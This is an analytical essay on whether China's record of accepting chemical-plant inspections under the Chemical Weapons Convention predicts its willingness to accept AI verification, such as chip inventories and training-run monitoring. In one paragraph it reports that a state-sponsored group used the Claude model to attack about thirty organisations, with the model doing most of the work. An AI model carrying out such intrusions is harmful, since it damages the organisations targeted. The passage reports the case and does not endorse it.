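# Why China's acceptance of chemical plant inspections may not predict its acceptance of AI inspections

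## The chemical inspections China accepted and the inference drawn from them

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to foreign inspectors. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. Members file declarations about their chemical plants with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them. China signed in January 1993, when the treaty opened for signature. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, it ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997. That was four days before the treaty took effect, so China counts as a founding member.

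OPCW inspectors have since visited China more often than any other country. China's State Council Information Office (2025) reports in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* that the country had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites.

Advocates of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes cite China's record of accepting chemical inspections. Any agreement that limited the most powerful AI systems would need a way to check that states were complying, and a common objection is that China would never admit outside inspectors. The chemical record appears to answer this objection, because China has admitted them hundreds of times in an industry it cares about. How strongly this suggests that China would accept AI inspections depends on exactly what it agreed to for chemicals, and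 why.

### The argument from the record

*Farewell to arms* (1997), a short item in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that China had earlier had reservations about signing the treaty because it feared that other states could use monitoring and inspection to interfere in its domestic affairs. The item is weak evidence, and it puts the treaty's start date a week too early. But this fear is common among governments that guard their sovereignty, and Beijing would probably have it about AI inspections too.

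China joined anyway, and it has continued to accept inspections for almost three decades under three successive leaders. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them. China then negotiated a temporary procedure with the OPCW that allowed some inspections to resume in 2022, and the full range had resumed by 2023.

Receiving inspectors also took real administrative work. A standing meeting of 17 government bodies coordinates it, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). An office in the industry ministry handles daily business, and regions with large chemical industries have their own agencies, in some places down to the county level. The visits also extend beyond civilian factories. In June 2019, OPCW staff paid a technical visit to a facility of the Institute of Chemical Defence, which belongs to the Academy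 of Military Sciences. The treaty lets each member keep one small plant of this type to make limited amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as research and protection.

The inference is that China guards its sovereignty but has still admitted foreign inspectors to its factories since the late 1990s, has found that it can tolerate them, and has built a bureaucracy to receive them. On this reasoning, its objection to inspection cannot be absolute, and it might let inspectors into data centres as well on suitable terms.

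Researchers on AI governance already look to the OPCW for lessons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements, including the chemical treaty, nuclear safeguards and the treaty against biological weapons. The researchers judged that inspection powers had been vital to the chemical and nuclear bodies and that the biological treaty had suffered without them. They concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification too. They were more cautious about China's willingness than about these institutional lessons. They saw early signs that Chinese leaders recognised the risks of advanced AI and could be interested in international approaches, but thought it "too early to tell how China will react" to actual proposals.

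### What the totals count

China has received the most inspections in large part because it has the most plants. In 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were above the threshold for inspection, about 28% of all inspectable sites in the world. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. China's 508 inspections are only about a tenth of that total. Since 1997, China has had roughly 0.4 inspections per inspectable site, and the rest of the world roughly 1.2. These rates are approximate because the dates of the figures do not match exactly and the number of sites has changed over the years, but small corrections would not close a threefold gap.

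Some of the inspections were checks on Japan. China had received 621 inspections by April 2023, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Of these, 475 fell under the treaty's article on permitted chemical activities, chiefly in industry. The other 146, nearly a quarter, took place where Japan is recovering or destroying chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China by 1945. China has good reason to want inspectors at those sites because it is the injured party as well as the host. Those inspections are therefore little evidence of how China feels about inspections of its own conduct.

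That leaves several hundred visits to Chinese plants, still more than any other country has had, but the number matters less than what happens during a visit.

### How a routine inspection works

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check that its declaration is correct, and it does not require any suspicion of a violation. DESNZ, the energy ministry that oversees these inspections in the United Kingdom, describes them to companies as a confidence-building measure that should also deter cheating.

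The procedure uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which are set out in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated text of the treaty. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or closely resemble those that have, and that have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, often because they are used in the late stages of making a weapon, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies once used as weapons and industry now makes in bulk.

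The treaty also covers many ordinary plants, known as "other chemical production facilities", that make organic chemicals not on its schedules. A plant falls in this class if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. These plants matter because some of them might be able to make weapons material.

Each year a member state declares the sites that exceed set amounts, with less detail required for less dangerous chemicals. For a Schedule 2 site it reports the owner, address, production capacity, quantities and why the site made or used the chemical. For a Schedule 3 site it gives production only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. For other chemical production facilities it supplies little more than a list of sites with their locations, main activities and rough output. Some declared sites fall below the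 higher threshold for inspection. A state must declare a plant at 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, for instance, but inspectors can visit only if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes.

The OPCW then chooses which sites to inspect. Every qualifying Schedule 2 site gets an initial inspection, which inspectors use to judge how often to return, based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored and how easily the plant could switch to making more dangerous ones. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities at random, weighted by geographical spread and what it knows about each site. China has disputed this selection method.

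Advance notice of an inspection and the length of the visit vary by class. The Schedule 2 figures come from the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Schedule 1 figures come from a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015).

| Class of site | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Limit on number of visits |
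|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 72 hours for a first visit, 24 hours for later ones | No fixed limit; depends on risk | No fixed limit; depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two per site per year |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two per site per year, and a national ceiling shared with other chemical production facilities |
| Other chemical production facilities | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two per site per year, and a national ceiling shared with Schedule 3 sites |

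For Schedule 1, the notice period ends when the inspection team arrives in the country, and for the other classes it ends when the team arrives at the plant. The host and the inspectors can agree to extend a visit.

The inspectors mainly check whether anyone at the plant is making a Schedule 1 chemical without having declared it. At Schedule 2 sites they also check that the declared quantities are correct and that no chemicals have been diverted to a weapons programme. They look at the areas where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment and the waste. They may not operate any equipment themselves. They can interview staff only with government representatives in the room. They can have photographs taken, but the host takes them and keeps a copy.

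Plant or government staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch, unless the host has agreed beforehand that the inspectors may do it, and the host may keep a duplicate. Samples are analyzed on site where possible. If the results do not settle the matter, the OPCW can send samples abroad to at least two laboratories it has approved. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, it needs the host's consent to send samples abroad, see records, or enter parts of the site beyond the declared plant.

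Within a day of finishing, the inspectors review their written preliminary findings with the host. They complete a final report within ten days. The report is confidential and may contain only facts relevant to the treaty, and the host can attach comments. If something remains unclear, the OPCW's Director-General first asks the government to explain. The matter goes to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board of 41 member states, only if that fails or if the facts suggest a breach.

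### The ceiling on visits to one country

The national ceiling in the table deserves a worked example, because it does a lot to explain what membership costs China. The rule covers Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities together. If a country has declared N sites in those two classes, it can receive in one calendar year at most

3 + 0.05 × N inspections, or 20, whichever is lower.

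The figure of about 1,700 Chinese sites comes from a report China submitted in 2008. *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, quotes the report as listing 1,737 inspectable sites out of 1,855 declared. With N at 1,700, the formula gives 3 + 85 = 88, so the ceiling is the lower number, 20.

N should exclude sites that handle only Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, but China's published totals combine all the classes. This does not matter, because the ceiling is 20 for any country where N is 340 or more, and China declared 1,450 sites in 2023. For its ceiling to fall below 20, more than 1,100 of those sites would have to handle only Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. That is hard to believe, because industry does not make the chemicals on those two lists in bulk.

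If the ceiling covered all of China's 1,390 inspectable sites, inspecting each one once would take about seventy years. Once a country has passed 340 sites, additional sites bring no additional inspections of this type. The ceiling does not cover Schedule 2 sites, each of which inspectors can visit up to twice a year. In 2022, when pandemic rules still applied, China received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection.

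### Challenge inspections

The treaty also provides for a much stronger measure, the challenge inspection. A member state that suspects another of cheating can have OPCW inspectors sent at short notice to any place on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. On paper, China has therefore agreed that any other member may demand an inspection of a Chinese military base.

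The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, giving the location and the grounds for suspicion. The inspected state must be notified at least 12 hours before the team lands. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. With 41 members that means 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council is divided or slow, the inspection goes ahead. The drafters thus put the burden on those who want to block a request. The Council's power offers some protection to a state that worries about harassment, but that state would need the support of 31 other members within 12 hours.

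Once the team arrives in the country, the inspected state can protect itself by disputing the boundary of the site. If the site is undeclared, the state can also delay access inside that boundary for up to 108 hours after the team's arrival. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits, log departing vehicles and take samples around the outside. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees.

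Once inspectors are inside, the rules of managed access let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to testing for scheduled chemicals. It may also require inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting an inspector look in from the door. Managed access is also available on routine visits to other chemical production facilities, so Chinese companies can use it even when there has been no accusation.

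No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When members have had concerns, such as over the use of chemical weapons in Syria, they have preferred missions that the OPCW set up for the specific case. The United States never requested a challenge inspection in China, even though a State Department compliance report for 2001 concluded that China had an active offensive research programme and possibly an undeclared stockpile, as NTI recounts. Washington later dropped most of that assessment.

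China's consent to challenge inspections is a real legal concession, and a notable one given its early fears, but it has never been tested. That matters a good deal for the inference, because no past case shows whether China would admit inspectors to a sensitive site at a rival's request, or how far it would stretch the managed access rules if it did.

China's conduct when the OPCW has gone beyond its routine work suggests where its limits lie. In June 2018 China and 23 other members voted against a decision on the threat from chemical weapons use. China holds that the treaty provides no basis for the OPCW team that identifies the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and it voted against the organisation's budget five years in a row because the budget paid for that work. On industry inspections, it says any improvement should add no burden on companies. These positions could be a principled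 defence of the treaty as written, but one would also expect them from a government that is comfortable with inspections as long as it knows their limits in advance.

In practice, China has accepted limited visits to sites it has itself declared, mostly with two to five days' notice. Each visit lasts one to four days, and for most of its chemical industry the number of visits per year is capped at a low level.

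### What an AI inspection could check

An AI inspection is any check by outsiders of a state's claims about its AI chips, data centres, training runs or models, whether on site or by technical means. No treaty yet obliges a state to accept one, so a description has to start with what could be inspected.

The simplest claim to check would be an inventory of chips. Training and running large AI models takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and specialised chips supply nearly all of it. A state could declare how many of these chips it has and where they are. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, which may house many thousands of chips, count them, read their serial numbers and compare the results with the declaration and the manufacturers' sales records. They might do the same at chip factories and warehouses. This would be fairly similar to a routine chemical inspection, in which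 inspectors walk around a site to check whether a list of its contents is accurate.

Claims about the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves it, are harder to verify. An agreement might forbid runs above some number of arithmetic operations. A run's total is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the duration. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40% of capacity for 100 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could say that the run was no larger than about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, the total at full speed. For a closer estimate, the inspector would need operating logs, electricity readings or measurements of the traffic between chips.

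The comparison with chemical inspections starts to weaken when inspectors need evidence of past activity. A reaction vessel leaves residues in pipes and waste, and a sample may reveal them some time after production has stopped. A finished computation leaves logs and files, which the owner can delete or alter. An inspector who arrives later may find the same chips doing something else, with no physical trace of what they did last month. Checking training runs would therefore probably require monitoring during the run rather than occasional visits.

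Inspectors could also try to find out which model is running. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and copies of it can run in any data centre with enough suitable chips. If a state had promised to run only models that had passed some safety test, inspectors could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file in use and compare it with that of the approved version. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. But inspectors would also have to make sure that the file they see is the one the chips are executing, and for that they would again need access to the machines in operation, or monitoring devices attached to them. To check how the model had been built or tested, they would need access to the developer's offices and staff.

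Whether China would accept AI inspections could depend on whether an agreement asks for only the first of these checks or for all of them. A yearly count of chips at declared data centres is close to something China already tolerates in its chemical industry, but permanent monitoring of training runs is not. The closer a check comes to the model itself, the more an inspector might learn that is unrelated to compliance. Even managed access fits awkwardly, because a chemical plant can reasonably log off its computers during an inspection, while a data centre's computers are what inspectors need to see.

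### Five conditions and the motives behind them

Two possible explanations for China's acceptance of chemical inspections lead to different forecasts for AI. China may be generally willing to accept inspection when a widely supported treaty calls for it. Or it may weigh each proposal separately and accept inspection only when the burden is small and it gets something in return. If chemical inspections met those conditions, we would expect much the same record under either explanation, so the record can't help us choose between them. Choosing requires examining how much the chemical treaty burdened China and what China gained from it, then asking whether AI offers anything comparable.

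Five conditions, that is, circumstances that lowered the cost to China of accepting inspection or raised the benefit, are candidates for the explanation:

1. China had no declared stockpile of chemical weapons to give up, although it did declare some small former production facilities.
2. Chemical weapons were of marginal military use to it.
3. Membership protected its access to export markets, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with states that stay outside.
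4. The treaty gave China a legal claim on Japan for the destruction of the abandoned chemical weapons.
5. The inspections exposed few secrets.

China itself has given only part of this explanation. Its claim on Japan is a prominent stated motive. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China as a victim of chemical weapons that has always wanted a complete ban, and calls the Japanese munitions the gravest historical issue within the treaty's scope. The State Council Information Office also presses Japan to finish destroying them. China has stated the trade motive only in part. It says it wants to promote the peaceful use of chemistry and remove what it regards as excessive restrictions on developing countries' access to chemical materials, technology and equipment. This is a general diplomatic aim, which is not the same as saying that China joined to protect its own exports.

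Outside observers infer the remaining three conditions from China's situation. These inferences may well be right, but they need a different kind of support, since no government is likely to announce that it renounced a weapon because it had little use for it, or that it let inspectors in because there was little for them to see.

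## No declared stockpile and a weapon of marginal military use

China's armed forces gave up very little when the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. China declared no stockpile, so it had no weapons of its own to destroy in front of inspectors. By the 1990s, its planners also had few uses left for such weapons. By contrast, the Chinese military expects to need more AI.

### What China declared

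A state that joins the treaty must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any facility that has produced them since the start of 1946. According to NTI, China declared small-scale production facilities in 1997 and has since destroyed them under verification. This was not unusual, as the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2014* (2015) records 97 declared production facilities in 14 member states.

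China has not made its declaration public, so outsiders know its contents only from secondhand accounts. Eric Croddy described them in the National Intelligence Council's *China and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a collection of papers by outside experts for a US government conference. He wrote that China reported destroying three facilities, which could have made anywhere from the low hundreds to thousands of tons of agent. Singh's *Chemical Weapons* (2008), a country profile for an Indian defence institute, puts the number at two or three. Singh added that Chinese sources call them pilot facilities, and found no information on which agents they made or how much. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because a plant that can make thousands of tons is too large to be a pilot plant. The programme may have been larger than the word "small" suggests.

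China may once have had a chemical weapons stockpile even though it declared none. Croddy believed that it had a significant quantity of chemical weapons until at least the late 1980s, though far less than the Soviet Union's 40,000 tons, and that it had since destroyed what remained, which was probably "quite small". Under the treaty, a state's stockpile is what it holds when it joins, so weapons that China scrapped beforehand would not have counted. If Croddy was right, China did give up chemical weapons, but at its own pace and without inspectors. The evidence is thin, and Croddy himself called the literature on China's offensive programme "practically nonexistent".

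### What disarmament cost the United States and Russia

The two largest possessors had a very different experience. Russia declared 39,967 tonnes of chemical agents. That figure leaves out the weight of the shells and bombs that held them, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes in SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*. The American total follows from the OPCW's figures for the end of 2014, when the United States had eliminated 24,923.7 tonnes, or 89.75%, of its most dangerous class of weapons:

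24,923.7 ÷ 0.8975 ≈ 27,770 tonnes.

This figure agrees with the one in the US Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*, which is more than 30,000 US tons, or about 27,200 metric tonnes. The eight states that declared stockpiles had 72,304 tonnes in total, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States therefore owned about 94% of the world's declared chemical weapons.

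The United States took 33 years to destroy its chemical weapons, starting in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and finishing in July 2023 with a sarin-filled rocket in Kentucky. Its treaty deadline slipped from 2007 to 2012 and then to 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*. Contractors at one Colorado depot had to destroy more than 780,000 mustard projectiles. The OPCW says Russia needed seven destruction plants, the last of which finished work in September 2017.

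Possessors also faced far more inspection. The OPCW keeps inspectors at every destruction plant for as long as it operates. They have unimpeded access, watch the process directly or through their own instruments, and sample the waste to confirm which agent the plant is destroying. By the end of 2014, this work had taken 201,463 inspector-days, not counting Syria. Industry inspections in all countries had taken 46,818, or about 16 per visit.

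China never had to accept a permanent inspector presence for weapons of its own. At the sites where Japan is destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, the OPCW inspects quarterly while destruction is under way. The chemical treaty offers a precedent for the continuous monitoring that AI training runs would probably need, but the main examples are the United States and Russia, which accepted it at plants whose only purpose was to destroy weapons they had already decided to give up.

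### Why gas had lost its military use

For most of the Cold War, China's best reason to own chemical weapons was the threat of a Soviet invasion. Croddy reports that Chinese military writers discussed contaminating the ground in front of an armoured advance with persistent agents such as mustard or VX. The attackers would have had to put on protective suits, scout ahead with detectors, and stop occasionally to decontaminate vehicles and perhaps themselves, which would have given Chinese forces time to regroup. The contamination would not have stopped the invasion, because Soviet troops were trained and equipped to fight on contaminated ground.

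The Soviet collapse removed even this limited use, and by the late 1990s Russia was cooperating with China militarily. Croddy doubted that India, China's remaining rival on land, justified keeping chemical weapons. Singh also thought that chemical weapons were suited only to a land war on the continent, and called a chemical war between China and India a theoretical possibility.

Chemical weapons were no better suited to a war over Taiwan. China would have had to deliver the agent by missile or aircraft against a population it wanted to rule, at the risk of massive American retaliation. Singh argues that a chemical attack on a US base elsewhere in Asia would probably have killed many civilians in the host country, because Chinese missiles were not very accurate. The agents also had technical limits. Sarin evaporates so quickly that an aircraft or missile spraying it has to fly low and slow,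 and is therefore easier to shoot down. Hydrogen cyanide has little effect unless its concentration is high enough to kill.

China already had nuclear weapons for strategic deterrence. In the same 1999 collection, Bates Gill and James Mulvenon judged that China was close to a credible minimal deterrent against the continental United States, meaning that enough of its missiles might survive a first strike to retaliate. They doubted that China had ever fully had such a deterrent before. It had several dozen long-range missiles, while the United States had 575 on land alone. But China's missiles could threaten American cities, and gas could not, since China had no chemically armed missile of intercontinental range. Croddy concluded that using gas against Taiwan would have been redundant for a country with nuclear warheads.

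China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so on paper it could not answer a gas attack with a nuclear one. That might have been a reason to keep some gas for retaliation. But two Chinese officers who wrote a handbook on chemical weapons called them a possible "fuse to ignite a nuclear war". If Chinese planners shared this view, gas would have brought them much of the danger of nuclear weapons with little of the deterrent value.

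The treaty also let China keep its defenses against chemical weapons. Its Anti-Chemical Warfare Corps, founded in 1950, trains and equips troops to survive chemical and nuclear attack. By 1987 the army was using 50 standard models of protective equipment. In October 2008 the military issued a new training outline to prepare the corps for terrorism and civil emergencies as well as war, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012).

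China renounced a weapon it hardly needed, and in return its strongest potential opponents gave up theirs. The United States, Russia and India were among the states that declared and destroyed stockpiles. Another asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, and an Associated Press report in the NZ Herald said it was believed to be South Korea. North Korea stayed outside the treaty, so the region still faced a chemical threat. Even so, China had spent decades preparing its troops for a Soviet chemical attack, and it gained more security from this exchange than it lost.

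Some Chinese military writing suggests that chemical weapons had more than marginal use. The officers' handbook claimed, wrongly, that the US-led coalition had moved some 2,700 tons of chemical agent near the Persian Gulf in 1991, and it described such weapons as "by no means inferior" to high technology. Other Chinese sources showed interest in binary munitions, which mix two less dangerous chemicals in flight and are easier to store. Croddy warned, however, that Chinese authors often copied Western publications almost word for word, so their writing is a poor guide to the army's plans. The view that the weapons were marginal is an inference from China's situation that no published Chinese decision confirms, but it explains China's actions better than the alternatives do.

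The treaty also left China's industrial capacity intact. Croddy observed that China was renouncing nerve agents just as its chemical industry had become able to make many kinds of them in large quantities. He wrote that, on a pessimistic view, China could rebuild a large arsenal fairly quickly in a crisis. Renunciation was therefore even less of a sacrifice, because China could reverse it if the treaty collapsed.

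China gave up almost nothing of military value by joining the treaty, but that alone did not make membership attractive. Croddy quotes an Iranian official who said China saw "a lot of liability with little benefit" in it. The remark is second-hand and concerned inspections, but Croddy also thought China was disappointed by how little technology and assistance it had received. If Beijing found even this treaty burdensome, it would presumably want much more in exchange for limits on something it valued.

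### The doubts about China's declaration

All this assumes that China's declaration was broadly accurate, which the United States doubted for years. In January 2001 the Pentagon said China had a moderate inventory of traditional agents. If that was right, either China gave up more under the treaty than it appeared to, or it accepted inspections expecting them to miss something. In the second case, the record would be a poor precedent for AI, since it would show only that China tolerates inspections it can evade. However, NTI notes that in 2011 the State Department assessed that China had declared its historical programme accurately.

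The remaining American complaints are about research. The State Department has raised concerns about Chinese work on toxins and on pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs that might serve as weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). Washington "cannot certify" China's compliance for this reason, according to a US report quoted in The Statesman. This is a narrower charge than hiding a stockpile. Routine industry inspections were not designed to settle it, because a laboratory programme needs only small quantities and may be run at a site inspectors never visit.

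### AI in Chinese military plans

The Chinese military is trying to acquire AI capabilities, and its published doctrine makes them central. Chinese military theory describes modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplied engines and armour, "informatisation" connected forces through computer networks, and "intelligentisation" means using AI and autonomous systems throughout the force. The government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

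A second policy, military-civil fusion, aims to move technology, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi has headed a party commission on it since 2017. The policy matters for an AI agreement because it makes civilian and military computing harder to tell apart. It does not mean that every Chinese AI company works for the armed forces, and its existence is weak evidence of how well it works.

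Procurement records are better evidence, since they show what the military has paid for. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined about 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, software for analysing intelligence, tools that predict when equipment will fail, and systems for recognising targets. It estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was a little under 1% of China's official defence budget, so AI was then more an important experiment than a main line of spending.

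The volume of contracts has remained substantial. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and institutes were prominent among the winners, but private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. These awards suggest that military-civil fusion has had some practical effect. They can't be compared with the 2020 figure to calculate a growth rate, because the two studies collected their records differently.

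There is less evidence of what the systems can do. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders had asked for systems based on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company. It also described an autonomous support vehicle, unveiled by the state arms maker Norinco, that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. A tender shows only that a military unit wants something, and the planning result is the developers' own claim. The military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, which shows that the hardware exists but not how much it can do without a human operator. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record against which to check this evidence.

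Cyber operations are the best-documented use. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations worldwide. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Because Claude is an American model, a limit on Chinese training runs would not have prevented the attacks.

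Much of AI's military value to China is therefore still expected value. That does not make AI easier to give up, because a government's willingness to give up a capability depends on how useful it thinks the capability will be. Chinese planners in the 1990s could see the uses of gas shrinking, while their successors have built a theory of future war around AI.

### Why a limit is harder to accept than a ban

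The chemical treaty bans chemical weapons for every member, whatever it held before, apart from small amounts allowed for research and protection. Nobody proposes to abolish AI in this way. An AI agreement would have to limit something that states continue to use and improve, for example by capping the size of training runs or the number of chips.

The choice of limit determines how much each country gives up. Suppose one country has 10 units of computing power and its rival has 4. A ban takes both to zero and eliminates the gap. A freeze at current levels requires no cuts from either country, but it makes the gap of 6 permanent. A common ceiling of 6 takes 4 units from the leader and lets the rival add 2. Each rule could pass for equal treatment, so the two governments would have plenty to argue about before they reached the question of inspections.

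A fixed limit on computation also permits more capable systems as the technology improves. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, negotiators would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its starting value to hold ability constant. China would thus be agreeing to revisions it could not predict, and its conduct at the OPCW suggests that it prefers obligations with fixed boundaries.

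A total ban is also easier for inspectors to verify than a cap. One undeclared mustard shell made last year is a violation. Under an agreement that caps a country's total AI chips, an undeclared room of chips may be evidence of a false declaration, but inspectors still have to add up all the other chips to learn whether the country is over its limit. Small errors matter less under a cap, but establishing compliance takes much more information.

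A limit would not necessarily burden China more than a ban. The burden depends on how far the limit falls below what a country has or expects to have. Under the chemical weapons ban, China had close to nothing to give up, while Russia had almost 40,000 tonnes. An AI limit set above China's largest training runs would not restrict it at first. If the United States were ahead, such a limit would bind the Americans sooner, and China might welcome it for much the same reason that it could welcome the destruction of Soviet and American chemical weapons. But China plans to catch up, and the same limit could later stop it from doing so, which its government would count as a loss.

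### What could take AI's place

China could do without chemical weapons because other weapons did the same jobs better. Nuclear weapons deterred attack, and conventional missiles and artillery could hit military targets without poisoning ground that Chinese troops might have to cross. AI has no equivalent replacement because it is less a weapon than a technology used in many military tasks. It can help a staff compare plans, sort satellite images, steer a drone whose radio link has been jammed, or search a network for weaknesses. Older software and more people could do some of this work, but more slowly, which would be a serious handicap against an opponent that still had AI.

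If nuclear weapons secure China's survival whether or not it has advanced AI, it can accept limits on everything else. This may be the best reason to think that a nuclear-armed state could ever agree to restrain AI, but it holds only if China's missiles can survive a first strike. Gill and Mulvenon describe how China moved towards solid-fuelled missiles on mobile launchers so that some would escape such an attack. An opponent with better AI might be able to search sensor data fast enough to find those launchers. Nuclear weapons could not then substitute for AI, because their own value would depend partly on which side had the better AI.

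This danger gives China a reason to want limits as well as a reason to resist them. China's smaller nuclear force would be safer if both countries actually stopped short of systems that could track mobile missiles, but less safe than it is now if only China stopped. China could tolerate some cheating by others on the chemical weapons ban because it kept its protective equipment and its nuclear weapons. It would have less to fall back on if an AI agreement failed, so it would need more confidence that the United States was complying.

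### Whether an agreement could spare military uses

An AI agreement might avoid much of this loss by leaving most military uses unrestricted. For example, it could restrict only the largest training runs and not drones, targeting or logistics. Governments would then give up some possible future systems but keep the ones they have. The chemical treaty also let China keep a lot, including its protective corps and its chemical industry.

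The argument works for some uses. A drone that recognises vehicles or holds its course without a radio link can run a fairly small model on its own chips. Training such a model takes far less computation than training a leading general-purpose one, so a limit aimed at the largest training runs would hardly affect it. The same is true of software that predicts engine failures. Much of the AI the Chinese military was buying in 2020 was of this type.

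The argument is weaker for command, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, where the military is beginning to use the same general-purpose models as civilians, as the interest in DeepSeek shows. China could keep the models it already has, but a limit on large training runs would slow the arrival of better ones for both the army and business. Nobody knows how much better models would add to an army that has yet to absorb the current ones. Chinese planners might conclude that they would add little, though published Chinese doctrine suggests that planners expect a substantial gain.

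Even a narrow agreement would have to be verified. A large training run can take place in a military data centre as easily as in a commercial one. If the agreement exempted military sites, either side could hide a forbidden run there, and the other would have little reason to trust the agreement. If it covered them, inspectors or their instruments would have to get close to computers that also do permitted military work. Military-civil fusion extends the problem to commercial data centres, where army projects may share chips with civilian customers. An agreement could therefore allow China to keep all its current military uses of AI and still require it to let outsiders near the computers that run them.

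## Access to export markets, then and now

China had little military use for gas, so it lost little by giving it up. But it also had to admit inspectors to civilian factories, which burdened companies that mostly had nothing to do with weapons. In return, members can trade the chemicals on the treaty's lists with each other, while states that stay outside lose part of that trade. This mattered to China because it was building what became the world's largest chemical industry, though the sums at stake in the 1990s were smaller than one might expect.

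### The treaty's trade rules

The rules are strictest for Schedule 1, the chemicals with little use except as weapons. Members may trade these only with each other, in limited quantities, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Both governments must tell the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, and the buyer may not pass the chemicals on to a third country (Zanders and French, 1999, *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). These chemicals have almost no commercial market, so the restriction would affect hardly any exporters.

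The Schedule 2 rule is the one that could hurt an ordinary chemical exporter. Under the treaty's annex, as FAS reproduces it, members may transfer these chemicals only among themselves. This restriction began on 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Until then, a member could sell to a non-member only if that country's government supplied an end-use certificate. In it, the government had to state the types and quantities of the chemicals, their purpose and the names of the users, and promise that nobody would use them for weapons or re-export them.

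A permanent rule for Schedule 3 chemicals resembles this interim arrangement and lets members sell them to an outsider that supplies a certificate. The rule covers only sales to outsiders, so members can freely buy Schedule 3 chemicals from them. A country that stayed out would have lost its Schedule 2 exports to members but could have kept selling them Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in far larger volumes. It could not be sure of keeping that market, because members were due to consider tighter rules for Schedule 3 after five years.

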